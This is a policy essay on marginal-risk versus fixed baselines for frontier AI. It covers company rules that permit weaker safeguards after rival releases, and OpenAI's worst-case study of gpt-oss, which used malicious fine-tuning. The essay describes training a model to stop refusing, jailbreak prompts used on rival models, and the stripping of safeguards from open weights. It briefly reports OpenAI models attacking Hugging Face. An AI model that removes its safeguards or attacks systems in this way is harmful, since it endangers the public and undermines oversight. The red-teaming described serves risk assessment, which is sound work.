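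That is close to Krueger's third objection, that the marginal approach is "anti-cooperative". He thinks developers should coordinate so that nobody builds systems with unacceptable risks. Such an agreement depends on each company expecting the others to hold back. If the accepted rule lets everyone proceed once one company has, each company has reason to expect the agreement to fail and less reason to keep it. Krueger says he is criticising the adoption of marginal risk as a policy, not the decisions of individual companies, which makes his position easier to defend. One developer may be right that restraint would be futile, but a government that writes the same reasoning into a rule is deciding for all developers and could set a different rule.

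For open weights, though, the agreement would have to include every developer able to publish a comparable model, and it could not affect models already released. It could help with capabilities that no open model has yet, because developers can still withhold them.

### How Krueger corrected his arithmetic

Krueger also argued that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Cutting the probability of human extinction by that factor would hardly make the risk acceptable.

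A commenter on LessWrong objected with an example. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that the outcome depends on whether the first such AI is well enough aligned with human interests to prevent disaster, which has a 10% chance. The commenter worked out the figures for two and three developers. Adding the case of a single developer gives this table:

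| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds about a thirtieth of the total, whereas Krueger's reasoning would have given a third. Krueger replied that his analysis had been "too naive" and added a footnote to the post saying that it overestimated marginal risk. One reason is overdetermination, as with models A and B. Another is correlation, because the developers all use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the others probably are too. He noted that more developers also means more competition, which may encourage risk-taking and raise the marginal risk.

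Krueger was right to add that his original shortcut works better when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

The correction arguably helps the commenter's broader case. In his example, the third developer's increment is small only because the first two have already made catastrophe very likely, so a test based on increments is most lenient when the total risk is highest. A ceiling of, say, 5% would have stopped the first developer, but applying it only to the third would achieve very little. The same difficulty arises in the example of the 4% and 4.5% models.

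He also objects that a developer can pass any incremental test by progressing at the same pace in smaller steps. He says a limit on how quickly a developer may add risk might solve this, but he hasn't seen anyone propose one.

### What other industries compare

Williams and colleagues say that the nuclear and transport industries use marginal risk too, but that it is unusual to compare against competitors. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

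European railways offer the closest parallel to the existing-model baseline. Under the principle of GAMAB, French initials for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from the French government's technical service for guided transport (STRMTG), explains the version that French law applies to trams and metros. A 2017 decree requires a new system's overall safety to be at least equivalent to the existing level, taking account of developments in good engineering practice, or to that of comparable systems.

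This is a relative test, which engineers can satisfy by matching the safety of what is already running. The decree does not name a tolerable number of deaths or cap the total. If a city opens a second tram line that is as safe and as busy as its first, it can expect about twice as many accidents, and both lines comply. GAMAB is therefore not a precedent for absolute limits. Railways do have some absolute limits as well. Global Railway Review describes upper limits on the rate of technical failures that could have critical or catastrophic consequences.

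European Union rules of 2013 allow a railway project to justify its safety by comparison with a similar system, but only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions. In France, project teams also need state inspectors to accept the reference system, and may use this method only when no relevant technical standards apply. An open model can join the existing-model baseline without any such approval, simply by being available for download, so a weakly safeguarded model that no regulator would have passed can make the next one look acceptable.

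The French guide also excludes an argument much like the one about users switching to Chinese models. A new tram line may attract people who would otherwise have driven, and since trams are safer than roads, it could save lives even if it were a little less safe than existing lines. STRMTG forbids project teams to count that benefit because doing so would inevitably make future systems less safe. As a result, if a city can't afford a tram that meets the standard, its residents keep driving and some of them die. French officials accept this to keep the standard from slipping. A critic of the existing-model baseline would similarly have to accept sometimes withholding a model whose release would have done no harm.

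The European rules also limit the accumulation of small risks. Engineers may set aside a hazard if it is so small that further precautions would be unreasonable, but the combined risk from all the hazards set aside must stay below a defined proportion of the overall risk. Critics of incremental testing want roughly the same for AI. The rule works on a railway because one organisation is responsible for the project and can see the whole list of hazards. Open models come from competing companies in several countries, and nobody has the authority to add up the risk from each release and block one that would exceed the limit.

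### Objections to fixed standards

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* discussed both incremental tests and fixed thresholds. It conceded that an incremental test may allow "risk creep", but raised several objections to thresholds set at one point in time and never adjusted. The Forum's members at the time included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments.

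The Forum warns that a fixed baseline or absolute limit could handicap developers who keep to it while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also doubts that developers could sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. Companies have a commercial interest in making these arguments, but they also raise a safety concern, since users who leave a careful developer may go to a careless one.

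The objection is even more serious for open-weight models. If a closed model exceeds a fixed threshold, its developer can add monitoring and keep selling it, but few safeguards on an open model still work after its weights are published. Once existing open models have raised risk by the permitted amount, no new open model of similar ability can pass, even if it adds no further risk.

The best answer is to apply the standard to everyone before the first dangerous model comes out. The Forum's point about sustainability supports seeking common rules as much as it supports giving up fixed baselines. However, a company acting alone before such rules exist is still at a disadvantage, and the models already published remain available.

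The Forum's other objection is that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose an attack succeeded 1% of the time in 2023. Laboratory equipment has since become cheaper, so the attack would now succeed 2% of the time without AI, and it succeeds 5% of the time with today's models. A developer using the 2023 figure would attribute a rise of four percentage points to AI, when AI caused only three.

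A fixed baseline should therefore freeze the list of AI models and let the rest of the world change. The comparison is then between today's world with AI and today's world without it. This works in principle but gets harder to carry out every year, because historical attack rates go out of date and experimenters will struggle to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

An absolute limit counts the whole 5%, including the part due to cheaper equipment, and AI developers could reasonably ask why they should make up for that part. The cause does not matter to the potential victims. A regulator would do best to look for whichever measure reduces the risk at the lowest cost, which might well be a control on the equipment.

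### Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter

Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

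*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement hosted by Microsoft, acknowledges that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse. It still calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would come too late for an open model already released. Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether open models pose a greater risk, rather than anyone assuming the answer in advance.

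Amodei does not choose a baseline, and his proposal could work with more than one. If testers ask whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, the answer doesn't depend on what rivals have published, and a pass mark would act as an absolute limit on each model. For misuse, this would also come close to limiting total risk, provided that attackers use the best model they can get. If testers ask instead whether the model helps more than those already available, they are using the existing-model baseline. Amodei doesn't say which result should block a release.

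He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. His main worry is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. If he is right, a small increase in attackers' success could matter a great deal, and giving defenders the same model would not offset it.

Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's participation. He thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Global testing would meet the Frontier Model Forum's condition for a sustainable fixed standard. In the meantime, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, partly because this would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Defenders of the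 existing-model baseline usually take foreign releases as given, but Amodei thinks policy can slow future ones. Some people have accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting restrictions to protect its business. He denies this and argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them.

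## Company rules that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released

Some large developers have adopted a position between a moving baseline and a fixed one. In the clearest version of this position, a company sets its own standard for handling a dangerous model but reserves the right to relax that standard if a competitor produces a comparable model with weaker protection. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six, including Meta, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

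These rules mostly concern closed models, because their developers have more safeguards to relax, but the competitor's model may be an open one.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its voluntary policy on severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as cyberattacks. OpenAI says a model that reaches High must have safeguards in place before deployment that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. The first version, from 2023, made no exception for what competitors do, but OpenAI added one in April 2025.

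OpenAI's exception applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. It may then require weaker safeguards in that capability area, but it must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this exception.

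The trigger can be met even if the competitor has released nothing and its model is less capable than OpenAI's. The High level covers everything from the first threshold up to Critical, so a rival model that barely reaches High could be grounds for relaxing the safeguards on an OpenAI model that is nearly Critical. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards before a deployment, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group looks at other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and at public evidence of how those companies protect them. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make the group more likely to judge OpenAI's own safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce it.

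### Which version applies after the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes changes concerning monitoring, alignment and security, and OpenAI did not mention the competitor exception.

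OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 framework. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to publish an update before any of its models became Critical. It does not appear to have published one by the end of November, so the exception is probably still in force. Its practice has become stricter in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new requirements for evidence of safety and reports that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

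OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet Californian and European law. Its rules for accepting risk contain no exception for competitors' releases. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. One of the risk tiers for chemical and biological weapons compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools. OpenAI can therefore use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and still use one that moves with competitors' releases to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

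### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Williams and colleagues write that the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first.

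In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own systems' contribution, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. It did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor. It could also have acted on a forecast that a competitor would pass a threshold, which raises the same problem as counting expected releases in the baseline.

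That exception lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed much of the rule it applied to. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

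Some of Anthropic's plans still don't depend on competitors. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it says it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. As written, this is stricter than the 2024 policy, which would have let the company weaken them.

For other decisions, Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it makes this argument and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision along with the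 chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited. This would meet part of Alaga and Chen's complaint, since readers would learn something about the total risk as well as the added risk.

An appendix commits Anthropic to stricter behaviour when competitors are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay its own work if necessary. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. The commitment does not apply if even one such competitor cannot make that case. Anthropic makes a separate commitment for when it has a clear lead, and says it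 would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

### Anthropic's 2023 baseline

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for at least one threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

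A model that can replace those specialists therefore crosses the threshold even if a rival has already published an equally capable one. The rival's release could still affect what Anthropic does next, because the company may justify going ahead with a marginal-risk argument. The footnote gives 2023 only as an example, and the threshold for known weapons has no date.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

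Williams and colleagues quote the other companies' provisions as of October 2025, and some may have changed since. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September 2025. It still said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also said it might adjust its recommended levels of security against the theft of model weights if a model was not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security.

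Microsoft compares a new model with existing open-weight models earlier in the process, when it decides whether the new model has a dangerous capability and at what level. An existing open model may therefore lead Microsoft to give the new one a lower rating that doesn't require the stronger safeguards. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks work similarly if its "existing tools" include other AI models.

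OpenAI's exception is more demanding than either approach because OpenAI must first admit that its model is dangerous and then explain why it is using weaker safeguards. In the passages Williams and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon do not promise to announce when a competitor's model has influenced a decision, or to remain more protective than the competitor.

### Whether anyone has used these rules

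No company appears to have announced that it was weakening its safeguards under one of these provisions. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it hasn't made one, though its Safety Advisory Group may still have given weight to competitors' models in an ordinary review. For companies that have made no such promise, the lack of an announcement is very little evidence.

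In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others move ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Two months later OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can hold to its own standard for a while without knowing that others will do the same. However, OpenAI was responding to problems with its own models, and it now says such costs are why the industry needs shared standards.

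Companies may also have legal reasons to avoid using these rules. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### What a company would have to establish

According to Williams and colleagues, a company using these provisions has to establish that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker than the company's, and that lowering the company's safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They say the companies' frameworks do not explain how to establish any of this.

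Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. OpenAI also treats its models as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. This is cautious when a company is judging its own model, but making the same assumption about a rival's model could justify weaker safeguards. A competitor that took ASL-3 as proof of Claude Opus 4's capabilities might have lowered its own safeguards, even though Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Other companies' published results may also be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. It helps when companies test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

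The second finding is even harder to make about a closed model. A rival's chatbot may help a tester with an attack even if its safeguards are not weak. OpenAI's own framework allows a model to answer such a request sometimes, if the company can identify and stop the user before too much harm results. An outside tester can't see that monitoring. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and according to Williams and colleagues they lack rigorous methods for evaluating even their own. In the statement describing the cost of its pause, OpenAI said it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position could hardly claim to have rigorously confirmed that a rival's safeguards were weaker.

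Both findings are easier to make about an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, try to remove its refusals and test what is left, and a copy running on the tester's own machine has no hidden monitoring. So the companies can be most confident in using their exceptions when the competitor's model is open.

The third finding requires a company to decide how large an increase in total risk is "meaningful", and to work out how far it can lower each safeguard without exceeding that amount. For misuse, that limit depends on whether attackers would switch to the competitor's model. For accidents, it depends largely on how many people use each product. Suppose a competitor has 10 million users and causes three serious accidents a year per million users, while a larger company has 200 million users and causes one per million. Together they cause 230 accidents a year. If the larger company relaxes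 its safeguards until it causes two per million, its safeguards are still more protective than its competitor's, but the total rises to 430.

All three findings have to be right. If the errors were independent, a company that was 80% sure of each finding would be only 51% sure of all three. The errors probably aren't independent, because commercial pressure pushes every judgement in the same direction. Williams and colleagues warn that this pressure may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

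### Justifying a release and justifying weaker safeguards

A developer that cites an existing model to justify a release is comparing a world with its own model to a world without it. A developer that cites one to justify weaker safeguards will usually offer its model either way. In the earlier notation, the added risk from weakening is

R(S with m, weakly protected) − R(S with m, strongly protected).

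In the invented example, attackers succeed 4% of the time with the best existing open model and would succeed 4.5% of the time with the new one if it had no safeguards. Suppose the new model is closed, and its safeguards limit attackers who use it to a 2% success rate. Those who know about the open model will use that instead, so the rate is 4%. It is still 4% if the company relaxes its safeguards enough for attackers to succeed 3.5% of the time with its model, but it rises to 4.5% if the company removes the safeguards altogether. On these assumptions, weakening the safeguards does no harm until the closed model becomes the attackers' best option.

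A more capable model reaches that point while its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's. The new model in the example adds to the risk once attackers can get more than 4% from it, even if its safeguards still stop some attackers and the open model's safeguards stop none. The relevant comparison is how much help attackers can get from each model, which depends on both its capability and its safeguards.

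The benefits also differ. If a developer withholds a model, honest users lose whatever it would have offered them. If it keeps strong safeguards on a model it already sells, they still have the model, though it may refuse some legitimate requests. Much of the gain from weaker safeguards goes to the company, which saves money and time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 for training and testing uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. These differences are a reason to ask for better evidence before a company lowers its safeguards. However, a company can restore the safeguards on a hosted model if it finds it was wrong, whereas it cannot take back an open-weight release.

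If OpenAI published the weights of a High-capability model, it would give up most of the model's safeguards, so deciding to release the weights would be almost the same as deciding to weaken the safeguards. To justify this, it would have to show that the remaining safeguards were sufficient, or rely on a competitor having already released a comparable model.

Google DeepMind's provision on security is easier to defend. Guarding a model's weights against theft achieves little if the thief can download an equally capable model for free. But the company has to be sure that the two models are equally capable, because once someone has stolen and published the weights, better security won't get them back.

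### Whether staying ahead of the competitor is enough

If safeguards could be scored out of 100, company A might start at 90 and company B at 80. If both follow OpenAI's condition, each must stay at least one point above any competitor whose weaker safeguards it cites. A can fall to 81, but B cannot then cite A to justify weakening its own safeguards, because A is still more protective, so the decline stops. A rule that only let each company respond to weaker competitors would not guarantee this, since A could drop to 70 and give B a reason to drop to 60.

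The condition works only if the companies judge each other's safeguards correctly. It would fail, for example, if B always underestimated A's safeguards by five points, even if A judged B's accurately.

| What happens | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 80 |
| A relaxes to one point above B | 81 | 80 |
| B thinks A is at 76 and relaxes to 77 | 81 | 77 |
| A relaxes to one point above B | 78 | 77 |
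| B thinks A is at 73 and relaxes to 74 | 78 | 74 |

Both now lose three points every round, although each believes it is the more protective. Real safeguards are also harder to rank than scores, because one company may have better refusals and the other better monitoring.

Even with perfect judgement, A and B could still weaken their safeguards in response to a third company, C, that follows no such rule. If C releases a comparable model with safeguards worth 40 points, A and B may both lower theirs to 41, and if C later drops to 20, they may drop to 21. The condition stops A and B from undercutting each other, but the least careful developer still determines how low they can go. If C's model is open-weight and users can strip its safeguards, C's score is close to zero, and almost any refusal or monitoring on a hosted model would count as more protective.

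At that point, only the condition about overall risk could stop safeguards from weakening further. OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk, or say whether it would measure a second relaxation against the original level of risk or the level after the first. It also does not promise to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves. Even if an open-weight competitor published a better-protected version, the old weights would still be available, and OpenAI could keep citing them.

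## How the added risk was measured for gpt-oss and Inkling

A developer that justifies a release by pointing to existing open models has to measure how much risk the new model adds to theirs. OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did the same for its Inkling models in July 2026. OpenAI published much more detail, so its study is the better guide to how such a measurement works and where it can go wrong.

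Before gpt-oss, developers of open models had often estimated a model's potential for harm by counting how often it refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. OpenAI instead made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could through further training, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, and compared the result with other models.

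### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good tools for training models, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because someone who could would gain little from the release.

The testers further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the methods OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first trained it to stop refusing by rewarding it whenever it complied with an unsafe request. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general science questions.

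OpenAI then tried to raise gpt-oss's ability in two fields. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger its Preparedness Framework tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the High level there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

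In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. The answer does not depend on what rivals have published. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, which required a comparison with existing open models.

### Results in biology

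OpenAI tested gpt-oss against three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. This version was meant to represent the most an attacker could get from the public o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. But outsiders can't use this version, and these methods may not recover everything it can do, so the comparison probably understates how much gpt-oss added to the help attackers could get from closed models.

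OpenAI ran four main biology tests. The expert scores come from the study and the model card.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly better than R1 |
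| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in 52 unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% | Below | Significantly better |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three tests. OpenAI also compared rival open models with the original gpt-oss without web access, the setup closest to how it had run the rivals. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near the original gpt-oss's level.

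The TroubleshootingBench results are the best evidence that gpt-oss added risk beyond existing open models. Even before malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open models on this test, though every model tested scored below the experts.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering dangerous pathogens, basic laboratory methods, virology, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3–5 points higher than R1 with web browsing.

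A good deal of that gap could be due to chance, even though averaging four tests and giving both models the same questions reduce random error. If a model gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way on the laboratory-methods test, which has 200 questions, and nearly ten on the virology test, which has 101. OpenAI says that some of its 95% confidence intervals are several points wide, which makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable.

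There is also some doubt about what the testers were comparing, because OpenAI estimated how well R1 would do with web access by using Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that its maker had implied was based on R1. OpenAI acknowledges that R1's browsing setup made SecureBio's comparison less certain.

A lead of 3–5 points on a test also doesn't mean that 3–5% more attacks would succeed. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back, and none of the tests involved laboratory work. A higher score could matter a great deal if it reflects help with the step where most attackers fail, but it could make no difference if they fail for lack of materials.

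OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* makes a slightly stronger claim, that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, although the tests did not measure harm.

### Cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, and not with any other open model, because even the most capable models then released were well below OpenAI's High level. The study therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss was below a fixed threshold, but it does not measure how much risk gpt-oss added beyond existing open models.

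The main tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find hidden text. On the professional-level puzzles, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

The testers also trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but doing so on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

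According to OpenAI, gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. If so, training it on more puzzles might not have helped, but better software around the model might have. OpenAI gave the model only basic tools, and acknowledges that models in other research have done better with software that tracks progress and divides the work among several copies of the model. The results are therefore closer to a lower bound on what a well-equipped attacker could achieve than to the worst case OpenAI was looking for.

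### How unequal testing changes the result

OpenAI put more effort into eliciting gpt-oss than the other open models, where eliciting means bringing out the most a model can do. It fine-tuned only gpt-oss, although it used prompts designed to get past the other models' refusals. In its own biology tests, it also ran the other models without web access. Attackers can fine-tune those models too, so the comparison tends to overstate the risk gpt-oss added.

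An invented example shows how much this can matter. The figures are scores on a test of dangerous knowledge.

| Which models the testers fine-tune | New model | Best existing open model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42 | 40 | 2 points |
| Only the new one | 45 | 40 | 5 points |
| Both | 45 | 46 | none |

Fine-tuning only the new model makes it look clearly better, even though an attacker would get slightly better results by fine-tuning the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated the worst-case capabilities of rival models, and says it lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all.

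But this error would make the added risk look larger, and OpenAI still concluded that it was small. Where a rival matched gpt-oss with less help from the testers, equal treatment would probably have improved the rival's results. Where fine-tuned gpt-oss did better, as in the SecureBio tests, the extra training could explain its lead. It can't explain the lead that the original model already had on TroubleshootingBench before fine-tuning. Web access might explain some of that lead, but probably not much, since the procedures were not online.

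Inflated scores for the comparators would have the opposite effect. Developers sometimes train a model on published test questions or very similar ones, which raises its scores more than its real ability. In the example, the best existing model might score 46 after fine-tuning but only 38 on fresh questions, while the new model scores 45 on both. The testers would then report no increase, although the new model adds seven points.

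The gpt-oss results don't settle whether this happened. Gpt-oss had its clearest lead on a new test based on unpublished procedures, as you would expect if rival models had trained on the older, published tests. But Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss on the tacit-knowledge questions, which were also unpublished. OpenAI's fine-tuning could also have inflated gpt-oss's scores, because some of the training data closely resembled ProtocolQA.

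OpenAI could have made the comparison more equal by also testing some of the ready-made "uncensored" versions of open models that it mentions. These cost almost nothing to download, although they would not show how much specialist training could add.

### How the baseline moved during the assessment

When OpenAI began its assessment, it mainly compared gpt-oss with R1. Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 before OpenAI had finished, so it added them to its own tests. SecureBio had already completed its analysis and did not test them.

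In its follow-up, OpenAI found that both new models were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss on tests relevant to biological security, and concluded that gpt-oss therefore did not significantly advance the state of the art. Without them, OpenAI would have had to rely much more on the comparison with R1, which gpt-oss beat in SecureBio's tests. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore became stronger during the assessment, even though the model had not changed.

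This is correct under the existing-model baseline, because an attacker could use the new models. But a result then needs a date and a list of the models it was compared with. A developer that expects a strong rival model soon can also improve its own result by waiting.

The late release of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 also weakens the outside evidence. OpenAI's evidence that gpt-oss did not advance the frontier came largely from tests it ran itself. The tests run with SecureBio, an independent organisation, compared gpt-oss with only one other open model, R1, and found gpt-oss ahead. Both results could be right, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 may be better than R1 at biology, but SecureBio did not check whether they are.

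### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked a small group of outside experts to review its fine-tuning methods. The group included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The experts made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the group had marked as urgent.

In October 2025, METR published an account of its review of the study. It had reviewed an early draft, descriptions of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, mostly to bring out more of the model's dangerous abilities and to add tests.

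METR considered six of its recommendations urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and only partly addressed the sixth. For the five, OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, added training data on errors in laboratory procedures, reported how results changed with more attempts, described its assumed attacker more clearly, and separated refusals from failures of ability. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level.

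That omission matters because the finding that gpt-oss is below High is the part of OpenAI's case that does not depend on rivals' models. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counts as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on that one test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them or explain the reasons for them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High.

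METR reviewed whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of publishing it. It also did not consider what might happen if, for example, a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained gpt-oss and published the result. The review is therefore evidence that OpenAI tried fairly hard to make gpt-oss dangerous, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI compared the model fairly with Kimi K2 and the others.

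METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI required it to remove a reference to how the draft and the published study differed on the criteria for High.

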